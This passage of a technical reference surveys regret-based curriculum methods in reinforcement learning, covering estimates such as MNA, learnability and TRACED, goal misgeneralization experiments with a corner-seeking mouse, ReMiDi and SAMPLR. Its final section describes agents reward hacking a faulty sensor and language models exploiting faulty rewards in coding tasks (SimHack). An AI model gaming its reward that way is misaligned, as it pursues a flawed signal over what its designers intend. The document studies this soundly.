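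Much of SFL's advantage therefore seems to come from simply leaving out levels that the student always or never solves.

SFL needs outcomes that are either a success or a failure. Monette and colleagues extended learnability to other returns, starting from the standard deviation of the student's returns on a level, σ_θ. Used alone, this sometimes gave high scores to levels where the student did very badly. They therefore multiplied it by a bell curve N centred on the average return over all stored levels:

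Generalised learnability = σ_θ × N(μ_θ; μ, σ²)

Here μ_θ is the student's mean return on the level, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of these returns over all stored levels. The bell curve cuts a level's score to about 14% of what it would be at the average if the student's mean return there is two standard deviations below the average. By design, the formula gives less training to levels where the student does unusually badly.

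### Where learnability falls short

Mead and colleagues compared the scores in the mazes with a key and a locked door, using students trained on 13-by-13 grids. They also compared them in ordinary mazes and in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The table shows average success rates over eight runs, with standard errors of at most 5 percentage points.

| Method and score | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
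|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL, learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR, PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |

In the key mazes, PLR with PVL or MaxMC did much worse than domain randomization, which trains on random levels, so prioritizing levels by a bad score can be worse than not prioritizing them. This is probably because a student that can't yet use the key succeeds only occasionally by luck, if at all, so both scores rank the mazes it most needs low. Domain randomization keeps supplying those mazes at their natural rate.

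Changing only the score to MNA raised PLR's success rate from 3% or 29% to 84%. The random supply of levels was the same, so this is strong evidence that the estimate matters.

SFL did better than domain randomization in the key mazes but much worse than the MNA methods. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability discards useful information because it depends only on whether an episode succeeded, not on what happened during it. SFL may also do worse because learnability gives rarely solved mazes low scores. A key maze that the student solves 2% of the time has a learnability of about 0.02, the same as a maze that it solves 98% of the time. SFL can therefore fill its training set with ordinary mazes of medium difficulty before it reaches the key mazes. With a prediction of 0.8 for all mazes, MNA would give the key maze a score of about 0.78 and the one solved 98% of the time a score of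 about 0.02.

MNA lost its advantage in Sokoban, where it did no better than MaxMC when combined with PLR and much worse when combined with ACCEL. A single unreachable box makes a Sokoban level unsolvable, so most random levels can't be solved, and many of the solvable ones are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may do better when hard levels make up a large share of those that score above zero, but they did not test this directly.

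SFL's 2% in Sokoban may have a simpler explanation. If a beginning student solves almost nothing, nearly every level has a learnability of zero and the score can't rank them. MaxMC can keep using one lucky success, because R_max stays high even if the student fails the next ten attempts.

Optimising a flawed score directly doesn't help either. When Mead and colleagues trained DEGen's generator to maximise PVL or MaxMC instead of MNA, its students did no better than students trained with domain randomisation, and usually did worse.

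### Adding errors about the environment

*TRACED* keeps PVL and adds a measure of how badly a second network predicts the environment. The paper splits regret at a single step into three parts: an error in the estimated value of the current state, the reward lost by choosing a worse action, and a difference in the value of what comes next. It argues that PVL covers only the first part. Its new estimate is

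TRACED estimate = PVL + α × ATPL

The average transition-prediction loss (ATPL) is the average error of a network with memory that predicts the student's next observation from past observations and actions. The coefficient α sets the weight of this error.

TRACED also adds a bonus called co-learnability, which is higher for a level if the estimated regret of other replayed levels fell after training on it. The bonus is meant to favour levels that improve performance on other levels. But training usually covers several levels at once, so the method can't isolate exactly which of them caused the improvement.

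After 10,000 updates, TRACED solved 66% of trials on 12 test mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for robust PLR, with ten runs per method. Robust PLR reached 65% after 20,000 updates. In a smaller comparison with five runs, TRACED's success rate fell from 70% to 65% without the co-learnability bonus and to 40% without the prediction error, so the prediction error accounts for most of the gain. In JaxNav with several robots, TRACED did better than robust PLR and about as well as SFL on the CVaR test, but this comparison used only three runs and about a fifth as much training as the original SFL experiments.

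Unlike MaxMC, learnability and MNA, TRACED's estimate can be well above zero on a level that the student has never solved. The prediction error rises when the student reaches an unfamiliar part of the level, whether or not the student succeeds. But the error is also high in unfamiliar levels that are unsolvable or easy, and low in levels where the student keeps failing in a familiar way. According to the paper, the measure also becomes noisy when the environment is very random, because training can't make random events predictable.

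*TRACED* argues in an appendix that adding ATPL with the right weight must reduce the worst-case error of the regret estimate. The proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that mistakes about the environment can change the estimated value by at most a multiple of ATPL, and then treats this upper limit as the actual change. For example, if the network predicts the colour of the floor badly but the colour doesn't affect the return, adding ATPL makes the estimate worse. The case for TRACED therefore depends on its experiments.

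### Is regret the wrong aim?

If the estimates alone were at fault, exact regret should work well wherever a program can calculate it. The JaxNav oracle supports this view, and so does NCC, the method from Monette and colleagues. When it used true regret, NCC had a large lead on the hardest solvable mazes, even over methods based on learnability.

But accurate scores don't always help. Monette and colleagues also tried true regret as the score in PLR and saw no improvement over MaxMC in the same mazes. This is weak evidence, since they mention it only in a footnote and give no figures. Still, it suggests that NCC's success depended on how it used the scores as well as on their accuracy.

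The best evidence against using regret to guide training comes from XLand-Minigrid, where the score close to true regret did worse than learnability and NCC beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. No program can calculate exact regret in this environment, so these experiments can't fully distinguish a poor objective from a poor estimate. But the score close to true regret used measured success rates rather than value predictions, so poor value predictions can't explain its weak result.

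Regret measures how much the student could gain from mastering a level, but not how easily it can learn to master it. If the student solves a maze once in a thousand attempts, regret is 0.999, but 999 of those attempts bring no reward to learn from. Learnability corrects for this by multiplying regret by the success rate. JaxNav also rewards the robot for moving towards the goal, so the student can learn something even from levels it nearly always fails. This may be why the regret oracle worked well there, but it can't be the whole explanation, because NCC did well with true regret in mazes that reward only reaching the goal.

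Regret is a good measure of whether a trained student still has serious weaknesses, but not always a good way to choose its next training level. If part of the regret is irreducible, even an adversary that uses exact regret can keep choosing levels from which the student has nothing left to learn.

Learnability moves the blind spot rather than removing it. With PVL and MaxMC, the student can miss out on levels that it solves occasionally but usually fails. SFL supplies more of those, but still gives zero to levels without a success. How much it misses depends on the number of attempts:

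| True success rate | Chance of no success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

SFL also discards its set of levels after each round of training, so a level that scored zero is reconsidered only if random sampling later produces a similar one.

This does little harm if practice on easier levels also teaches the student to solve the harder ones. In JaxNav, a robot that learns to turn one tight corner can probably use the same skill in a map with five. In the key mazes, practice on ordinary routes doesn't teach the student to pick up a key and open a door. Learnability should therefore work well in JaxNav and less well in the key mazes, as it did in the experiments.

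Fixing the score for levels that the student never solves requires information from outside the student's attempts. In a simple maze, a shortest-path program can confirm that the cheese is reachable, so the generator can safely give the third maze in the table a score of 1. For language models, SPADE's privileged hint plays a similar role by acting like an antagonist that has information the student lacks and is therefore less likely to fail in the same places.

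Even then, the student gets no reward on the third maze until it solves that maze once. The generator would also have to supply easier versions that the student can sometimes solve, as ACCEL does in Sokoban by adding one box at a time.

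## Rare levels that reveal a wrongly learned goal

A student can fail a level even though it has all the skills the level requires. Suppose the cheese was in the top left corner of nearly every training maze. A mouse that learned "go to the cheese" and a mouse that learned "go to the corner" behave the same way in those mazes and earn the same reward. If the cheese is somewhere else, the second mouse still navigates the maze skilfully, but it goes to the empty corner.

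This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al.) gave the first explicit demonstrations. DeepMind (2022) contrasts it with specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. The mouse got a reward only for reaching the cheese, but the training mazes hardly ever showed that the corner was worthless without it.

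The 2025 paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is the most direct test of whether regret-based generators find failures of this kind.

### Levels that separate two goals

Reaching the cheese is the intended goal here, and reaching the corner is a proxy goal. On a distinguishing level, pursuing the proxy goal gives a poor result under the intended goal. Formally, a level is C-distinguishing, for a constant C, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best achievable return under the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.

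A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, though a corner-seeking mouse may run into the cheese by luck. If walls make the cheese unreachable, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns zero reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the danger a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the student encounters after training. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

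### Two theorems

The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises the average return on a fixed mix of levels. Real training stops at a policy that is only approximately optimal, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best. Suppose also that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, that 90% are after training, and that all of them are solvable. Ignoring the discount, and assuming the corner-seeking mouse never finds the cheese by luck, the two mice compare as follows:

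| Learned goal | Average return in training | Average return after training | Largest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 0.1 | 1 |

The corner-seeking mouse loses only 0.01 in training, so it passes. In general, if α is no larger than the tolerance ε, some policy is within ε of optimal in training but pursues the proxy afterward and falls more than βC short of the best return.

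This theorem proves only that such a policy exists, and the cheese-seeking mouse passes too. Training could produce either one, depending on which is easier to learn, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

The second theorem applies the same tolerance to the worst regret across levels. When the student can see the whole level, a single policy can be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst regret is 0. A policy within 0.02 of that has a regret of at most 0.02 on every level, and therefore on every mix of levels. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 on some levels, so this bound excludes it even if the designer doesn't know what the proxy is or which levels reveal it. Conversely, a policy within ε of optimal on every mix must have a worst regret of at most ε.

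The comparison is uneven, because a tolerance of 0.02 on every level is much harder to meet than a tolerance of 0.02 on average. The theorem also assumes that the generator always finds the rare levels. An appendix relaxes this assumption by showing that if the generator's levels always have an average regret within η of the true maximum, the student is within ε + η of optimal. But a generator that never moves the cheese out of the corner finds no regret in the corner-seeking mouse. The mouse's true maximum regret is 1, so η is also 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

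The argument therefore requires that the generator can produce distinguishing levels, that the reward is correct on them, and that the student sees the whole level. If the student sees only part of it, some regret may be irreducible, as in the two mazes with the fork. The guarantee then weakens by the difference between the irreducible regret of the worst mix of levels and that of the levels the student meets after training.

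A generator that instead minimises return does not provide this protection. If even one maze is unsolvable, every mouse has the same worst-case return, so the corner-seeking mouse scores as well as any other.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments, each with an intended goal and a tempting proxy:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse's maze from the start of this reference, the proxy is to go to the top left corner.
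- In Cheese on a Dish, the maze also contains a dish, and reaching either object ends the episode. Only the cheese earns a reward. In non-distinguishing levels the cheese is on the dish, and in distinguishing levels the two are usually apart.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys and uses up one key to open each chest, which earns a reward of 1. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that values keys for their own sake does well when keys are scarce, but wastes time on them when they are plentiful.

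In Keys and Chests, the split is only approximate because the effect of collecting too many keys depends on the layout. Delay alone reduces a chest's reward by at most about 12%, so a large loss of reward means the mouse left chests unopened.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained students with domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL. All three methods drew random levels from the same source, where the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as extra comparisons. Students trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, then played 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

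A run of 200 million steps with domain randomization uses roughly 1.6 million random levels. At the highest share of distinguishing levels below 1, about 10%, the run includes about 160,000 levels that can reveal a wrongly learned goal. At the lowest share above 0, about 0.001%, it includes only about 16.

Robust PLR and ACCEL each used two scores. The first is a sampled estimate, calculated by subtracting the student's current average return on a level from its highest return so far on that level. The second replaces the highest return so far with the exact best achievable return, which a shortest-path program calculates for the two cheese environments. For Keys and Chests, a program compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The exact score shows what a much better estimator might achieve.

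In the main experiments, ACCEL made 12 small edits at a time to a level. An edit could add or remove a wall, move the mouse's starting square or, in Keys and Chests, move a key or a chest. No edit could move the cheese out of the corner, separate it from the dish or change the number of keys. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a distinguishing level, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

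A low score on the test levels could also come from a lack of skill. To check this, the researchers measured how well students did on non-distinguishing levels and how often they achieved the proxy goal on distinguishing ones. Nearly all students did well on non-distinguishing levels. When students did badly on distinguishing levels, they tended to achieve the proxy goal, as goal misgeneralization predicts.

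### How rare the levels can be

Students trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish.

The regret-based methods usually worked at much smaller shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked at 1%, and some worked well below that. ACCEL with the exact score worked in all three environments at every share above 0. At the lowest of these shares, it had only about 16 random distinguishing levels to start from in a whole run of either cheese environment. So few were probably enough because ACCEL can make many edited copies of a single distinguishing level, and each copy stays in the buffer as long as the mouse keeps failing it.

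The generators did this by changing the training mix. With one exception, in Keys and Chests, they selected distinguishing levels more often than those levels would have appeared by chance. If Cheese in the Corner requires a share of about 10%, a generator has to multiply a share of 1% by ten, and a share of 0.001% by ten thousand.

The regret-based methods also used more computation, although all methods learned from the same number of steps. A regret-based run in either cheese environment took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization. To test whether longer training would eliminate the difference in results, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization in Cheese on a Dish to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1%, its students gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At smaller shares, they still did worse than most regret-based students after 200 million steps.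 The evidence is modest, with three runs per setting, but the extra computation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The threshold for domain randomization also depends on how easy the proxy is to learn. The mouse's input in Cheese on a Dish consists of several layers, each a map of one kind of object. The main experiments used six identical layers for the dish and one for the cheese, to make the dish easier to learn. With a single layer for the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Extra layers made students trained with domain randomization much more likely to pursue the dish, but had little effect on those trained with the regret-based methods. In CoinRun, a platform game, Di Langosco et al. had found that a share of 2% prevented misgeneralization. So no single percentage makes ordinary training safe in all cases.

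In another experiment, the training levels that distinguished the two goals placed the cheese only within a small square around the corner, while the test levels placed it anywhere. The regret-based methods again selected these training levels more often than chance, and in some cases their students learned to find the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization failed for every size of square. A generator may therefore be able to correct a wrong goal without producing the exact situations the student will face, as long as it produces some levels where the two goals conflict.

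### When the estimate hides the wrong goal

For every regret-based method except ACCEL with the exact score, students pursued the proxy when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold. Robust PLR with the sampled estimate was the least robust overall. It relies on chance to produce distinguishing levels, and its estimate is 0 for any maze in which the mouse has never reached the cheese.

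The worst result came from Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than domain randomization. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so a mouse that concentrates on keys is unlikely to open many of them by chance. Suppose such a mouse plays one level of each kind, and ignore the discount:

| Level | Most chests it could open | Most it has ever opened | Its average | True regret | Sampled estimate |
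|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The sampled estimate is higher for the ordinary level, although the mouse has more to gain from the distinguishing one. ACCEL then fills its buffer with variants of the ordinary level. Domain randomization avoids this because it doesn't use the estimate. The same bias affected Robust PLR less than ACCEL, probably because Robust PLR doesn't make variants of the levels it overrates.

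ACCEL succeeded in this environment when it used the exact score with the same edits and random levels. This is strong evidence that the estimate caused the failure.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue for minimax regret training partly because they expect it to improve as AI systems become more capable. A more capable generator should be better at finding or building rare high-regret levels. In Keys and Chests, however, the more flexible generator did worse when its score was biased, so this argument holds only if regret estimates improve along with the generators.

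MNA, a newer estimate from Mead and colleagues, might help with the corner-seeking mouse. If the mouse's value function has also learned that the corner brings a reward, it predicts a return close to 1 as the mouse approaches the empty corner. The missing reward would then raise the MNA score, but only if the mouse had reached the cheese in that maze at least once. Mead and colleagues did not test MNA on wrongly learned goals.

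### Edits that can create the missing levels

When the share of distinguishing levels is exactly 0, robust PLR never sees one, and neither does ACCEL with the edits from the main experiments. An appendix compares those edits with three other rules:

| Edit rule | Effect on the kind of level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve (main experiments) | Copies of a distinguishing level stay distinguishing | Robust at small shares, except in Keys and Chests with the sampled estimate |
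| Redraw | Each copy becomes distinguishing with probability α, whatever it was before | Less robust than Preserve |
| Mixed | About 35% of copies keep their kind, and the rest are redrawn | Between the other two |
| Free | Places the cheese at random, or makes either keys or chests scarce with equal probability | Fills the buffer with distinguishing levels even at a share of 0 |

Comparing Preserve with Redraw shows the value of building on a distinguishing level once one is found. Unlike Preserve, Redraw can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. But when α is 0.0001, it also turns nearly every copy of a distinguishing level back into an ordinary one, so finding one by luck doesn't lead to more.

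The Free rule worked with both scores, including in Keys and Chests. Its success is not very surprising in the cheese environments, because most edited levels there are distinguishing regardless of the level the generator started from. Domain randomization would probably do well too if its random levels varied the cheese as freely.

The designer can write the Free rule without knowing that the mouse might prefer the corner, but edits must be able to change the cheese's position. A designer who assumes that the cheese always goes in the corner might not allow such edits, and then no maze in the level space could reveal a preference for the corner.

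### Follow-up work in 2026

Three papers from 2026 add to these results, although none of them repeats the comparison between generators.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) examines how a mouse's policy changes during training in a simplified Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In the main setting, the cheese was in the corner in 40% of levels and at a random position in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner and collected the cheese if it could do so on the way. It went straight for the cheese only later. So a mouse can go through a corner-seeking stage even when levels with the cheese elsewhere are common, and if training stops too early, it will still seek the corner.

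Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. In their theory, a simple policy with higher regret wins until the number of training episodes n reaches a critical value n*, where

n* / log n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret)

If distinguishing levels become ten times rarer, the difference in average regret between the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies falls to a tenth, and n* rises more than tenfold. This could explain why domain randomization works so poorly when distinguishing levels are a small share of the total. It also suggests that a generator that supplies more of these levels should shorten the corner-seeking stage, but Elliott and colleagues did not test regret-based generators. Their formula describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and exactly how it relates to ordinary training is still unknown.

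The order of training may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most agents were trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. After the second stage of training, agents still preferred features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. Shape generally influenced their choices more than colour.

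If a preference for the corner persists in the same way, distinguishing levels that arrive late may only partly correct it. However, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal object, so these agents never lost a reward by pursuing the old goal. An agent that pursues the wrong goal in a distinguishing level does lose reward, so these levels may correct a preference more effectively than the second-stage mazes did.

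Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure performance by regret, the shortfall from the best case. They argue that regret can't separate a merely suboptimal result from a catastrophic one, and they propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with what people want, such as a Minecraft city after random blocks have replaced every building.

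Suppose the best possible agent would bring a city's value to 100, the city is worth 60 without an agent, and random blocks are worth 0. An agent that brings the value to 70 has a regret of 30 but is still useful. One that brings it to 50 has a regret of 50 and does harm. One that brings it to 10 has a regret of 90 and has destroyed five sixths of the city's original value.

By this standard, the corner-seeking mouse is useless rather than harmful, because it earns 0 when it misses the cheese, the same as if there were no mouse. The experiments show that regret-based generators can find and correct a wrongly learned goal, but not that they would prioritise correcting one that does damage. A generator that maximises regret treats a missed benefit the same as an equally large loss.

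## When true regret picks the wrong levels

Better regret estimates would fix many of the failures described so far. But even a generator that had the exact regret for every level could train the student badly. It could keep choosing levels from which the student has nothing left to learn, or teach it the wrong probabilities for things it can't observe. Any fault in the reward function would also carry over to regret, because regret is the difference between two sums of reward.

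### Regret that never goes away

Beukman and colleagues illustrate irreducible regret with two T-shaped mazes. These work like the two mazes with the fork, except that a wrong turn pays −1 instead of 0. Regret depends on how the student chooses:

| Student's rule | Regret, goal on the left | Regret, goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 0 | 2 |
| Always turn right | 2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | 1 |

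As with the fork, tossing a coin minimizes worst-case regret, which here is 1. If the level space also includes ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns a reward of at most 0.9 and failing earns 0, regret in those mazes can't exceed 0.9, even for a student that never solves any of them. The generator therefore trains the student only on T-mazes, half of each kind.

The adversary and student are then in equilibrium, and the student has a minimax regret policy whether it solves every ordinary maze or none. How well it does on ordinary mazes depends on the network's starting weights and what it learned before T-mazes came to dominate training. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The student could avoid this loss because T-mazes look different from ordinary mazes. It could toss a coin in the T-mazes and take the shortest path everywhere else, and its worst-case regret would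 still be 1.

Spreading the training more evenly, as Monette and colleagues do with the entropy term in NCC, helps only a little. Suppose half the levels are T-mazes and NCC uses the same entropy setting as in its maze experiments. Ordinary mazes with a regret of 0.9 would get about 4% of the training, and about 0.2% once the student had reduced their regret to 0.8. Scoring levels by learnability doesn't solve the problem either, because a coin toss succeeds in a T-maze half the time, which gives T-mazes the highest possible score.

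### A tie-break between minimax regret policies

Minimax regret treats all policies with the same worst regret as equally good. Beukman and colleagues add a tie-break, which they call Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It works in rounds:

1. The student and the generator play the usual regret game until they reach an equilibrium.
2. The method freezes the student's behaviour in every history of observations and actions that can occur on the levels the generator used.
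3. Those levels leave the game, and the two sides play again on the remaining ones. The student can change its behaviour only in histories that are not frozen.
4. The rounds continue until the generator has used every level.

In the example, the first round fixes the coin toss. In the second round, the generator can choose only ordinary mazes, so the student learns to solve them.

No round can increase the student's worst-case regret. Its behaviour on the removed levels is frozen, so its regret there stays the same. On the remaining levels, the student could always keep its old policy, so its worst regret can't rise. But the result isn't always the best possible on those levels. If one of them starts out looking exactly like a removed level, the student must keep its frozen behaviour until the two look different.

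Minimising worst-case regret afresh after every observation is simpler than the refinement but can increase regret, as Beukman and colleagues show with a bet. A student sees a signal that is right 99% of the time about whether it is in level A or level B, then bets $100 on the level. If it always follows the signal, it wins $98 on average in either level, which is a regret of 2 because always betting correctly would win $100. Now suppose the student recalculates regret after seeing the signal for A. Betting on A has a regret of 0 in level A and 200 in level B, and betting on B has the reverse. Without a prior, the student minimises the worst case by tossing a coin. If it does this after either signal, it wins nothing on average and its regret is 100. The refinement avoids this because it changes behaviour only in histories that never came up in earlier rounds.

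### ReMiDi

The ReMiDi algorithm (short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is a practical version of these rounds, built on robust PLR:

1. Run robust PLR for a fixed number of updates, 1,000 in the mazes, and assume that it has roughly reached equilibrium.
2. Start a new buffer. Whenever the student plays a candidate level, repeat its actions in every level from the earlier buffers and compare what it would have seen.
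3. Reject the candidate if it looks the same as one of those levels from start to finish. Otherwise, store it if its regret is high enough.
4. Train on the new buffer, but update the policy only on the parts of an episode that the student can tell apart from the earlier levels.
5. After the same number of updates, start another buffer, up to a fixed total of four in the mazes.

Beukman and colleagues gave both ReMiDi and ordinary robust PLR exact regret wherever they could calculate it. They ran each method ten times in four settings:

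- In the T-maze example, half of the random levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR came to train almost exclusively on them and did badly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi trained on T-mazes at first, then moved on to ordinary mazes and solved many more of the tests.
- In another maze experiment, half of the random levels blindfolded the student by replacing its observations with zeros. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on these levels. It still solved many of the test mazes, but fewer than ReMiDi.
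- In a game with 64 levers, one lever is correct, and the student either sees which one or has to guess. Guessing pays 10 or −10, while levels with a visible answer pay 1 or −1. The best guesser has a regret of about 19.7, but regret on a visible answer is never more than 2. Both methods guessed correctly about 1.6% of the time, which is the best possible. With the answer visible, ReMiDi's students always pulled the right lever, while robust PLR's failed.
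- In the last setting, simulated robots either had to walk or had to guess a hidden action worth 10,000 or −10,000.

The table shows mean returns on the walking task:

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Return-minimising generator | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues designed the experiments to contain a lot of irreducible regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that current regret estimates are too inaccurate for a generator to settle on the levels with the highest true regret. They expect the problem to grow as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

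ReMiDi also has to determine whether a history could have occurred on an earlier level. In these experiments, it could check by repeating the student's actions, because the environments weren't random. In a random environment, the same actions can lead to different observations, so the method would need a learned model of which histories are likely. Because ReMiDi trains one network throughout, later updates can still change behaviour that should be frozen.

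### Learning the wrong odds

Stagnation removes useful levels from training, but a generator can also do harm by changing how common they are. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied a game in which the student walks through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. One fruit is correct in each level, but the student can't tell which. The reward is 3 for eating the apple when it is correct, 10 for eating the banana when it is correct, and 0 for a wrong choice. In reality, the apple is correct 70% of the time.

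Always eating the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the banana is the better choice. The apple becomes better only when it is correct more than 10/13 of the time, or about 77%.

A regret-maximising generator chooses levels without using these odds. If the student always eats the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the generator supplies only apple levels. The student then learns to eat the apple, which raises its regret on banana levels to 10, and the generator switches to those. If the student and generator ever reach an equilibrium, the apple is correct in 77% of training levels, and the student eats the banana 77% of the time. At the true odds, this policy earns about 2.8, only slightly below 3. But training may not reach an equilibrium, and in the experiments, the share of apple levels under robust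 PLR rose and fell rapidly.

Jiang and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. It matters only for facts the student can't work out from what it has seen so far. If a sign in the last room named the correct fruit, the student could follow it no matter how often the generator chose apples.

The simplest correction is to stop the generator from controlling the hidden fact. The program draws the correct fruit at the true odds, and the generator chooses only the rooms. With this change, robust PLR's students learned to eat the banana whenever they reached the fruit, and solved levels with more rooms. Domain randomization also uses the true odds, but its students struggled to get through the rooms, and their average return levelled off at around 1. Unmodified robust PLR did worst.

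### SAMPLR

Drawing hidden facts at their natural rate gives the student little practice with rare ones. Black ice is uncommon, but a driver still has to learn how to handle it. A generator could supply more icy roads, but the student might then conclude that ice is common and drive too slowly in good weather.

SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, lets the generator put the student in unusual situations but makes the student learn from consequences that follow the true odds. Jiang and colleagues tested it in a racing game in which some stretches of track have invisible ice and no grip at all. The share of icy stretches varies from track to track and averages about 6%. At each step of a replayed track, SAMPLR does the following:

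1. It works out how much ice to expect on the rest of the track, given the stretches the car has already covered. After 20 stretches without ice, the expected share is about 3%. If 10 of the 20 were icy, it is about 31%.
2. It copies the exact position and speed of the car into a second simulator and redraws the ice ahead at these odds.
3. The student acts, and the second simulator calculates the reward and the next state.
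4. The student learns from this imagined step instead of the real one.

The student can therefore practise on a very icy track and still learn that ice is unlikely on a track where it hasn't encountered any. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the trained student comes within ε of the best policy for the true odds on the levels chosen by regret, it comes within ε on every level, including rare ones.

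They trained ten students per method for 5 million steps and tested them on Formula One tracks. These are the mean returns:

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with ice at true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
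| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did best on icy tracks and lost almost no performance at realistic odds. Robust PLR did worst in every row. Its students saw less ice in training than the others, so excess caution doesn't explain the result. Jiang and colleagues suggest they saw less ice because a driver can get more reward on a dry track, which leaves more room for regret. A regret-based generator can therefore distort the odds in either direction, and it may be hard to predict which.

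These results come from nearly ideal conditions, since the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first and the program could calculate the odds exactly. In general, SAMPLR needs the true distribution of the hidden facts, or a good estimate of it, and a simulator that it can reset to any state. The generator also has to keep supplying every situation that can occur in reality. Beukman and colleagues point out that stagnation can prevent this, because a generator may put all its probability on levels with irreducible regret.

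### When the reward is wrong

So far, the reward has been correct. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the designer's true reward function from the approximate one that the agent optimises. A generator can measure regret exactly only under the approximate one. In the mouse's maze, the two kinds of regret can come apart like this:

| Fault in the reward | What the mouse does | Regret under the intended goal | Measured regret |
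|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores damage to fragile squares | Takes a careful detour of 20 moves | 0 | 0.02 |
| Ignores damage to fragile squares | Tramples them on the shortest path | High | 0 |
| Pays 5 for touching a faulty sensor | Goes to the cheese | 0 | 4 |
| Pays 5 for touching a faulty sensor | Goes to the sensor | 1 | 0 |
| Pays nothing for the cheese | Never finds the cheese | 1 | 0 |

When the reward leaves out a harm, the generator misses the damage and slightly favours levels where the student is careful. Training on those levels teaches the student to stop being careful. If the reward gives no credit for the right behaviour, the level looks unsolvable and the generator stops selecting it.

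The faulty sensor is probably the most dangerous case. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses a similar fault in a small box-moving game. One cell at the bottom wrongly pays 5, and the agent can earn the most by pressing it repeatedly, which moves the box away from its intended position. If one maze in 10,000 contained such a sensor, the mouse might never learn to use it under domain randomization. A generator with exact regret would rank this maze above every ordinary one, where regret is at most 1, and keep supplying it until the mouse went for the sensor. An estimate based on the mouse's own best return would not reveal the fault until the mouse touched the sensor by chance. A more accurate measure of regret can therefore make training worse when the reward is faulty.

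Some evidence from language models suggests that the choice of training tasks affects how soon an agent exploits a faulty reward. *SimHack* (2026) compared eight ways of ordering coding tasks, including four that people had designed and selected with a simulator to delay such exploitation. In real training, exploitation started later with these four, and just before it started, the models wrote correct code 4.7% more often in relative terms. The experiment did not include regret-based generators, so it supports only the general point that task selection matters.

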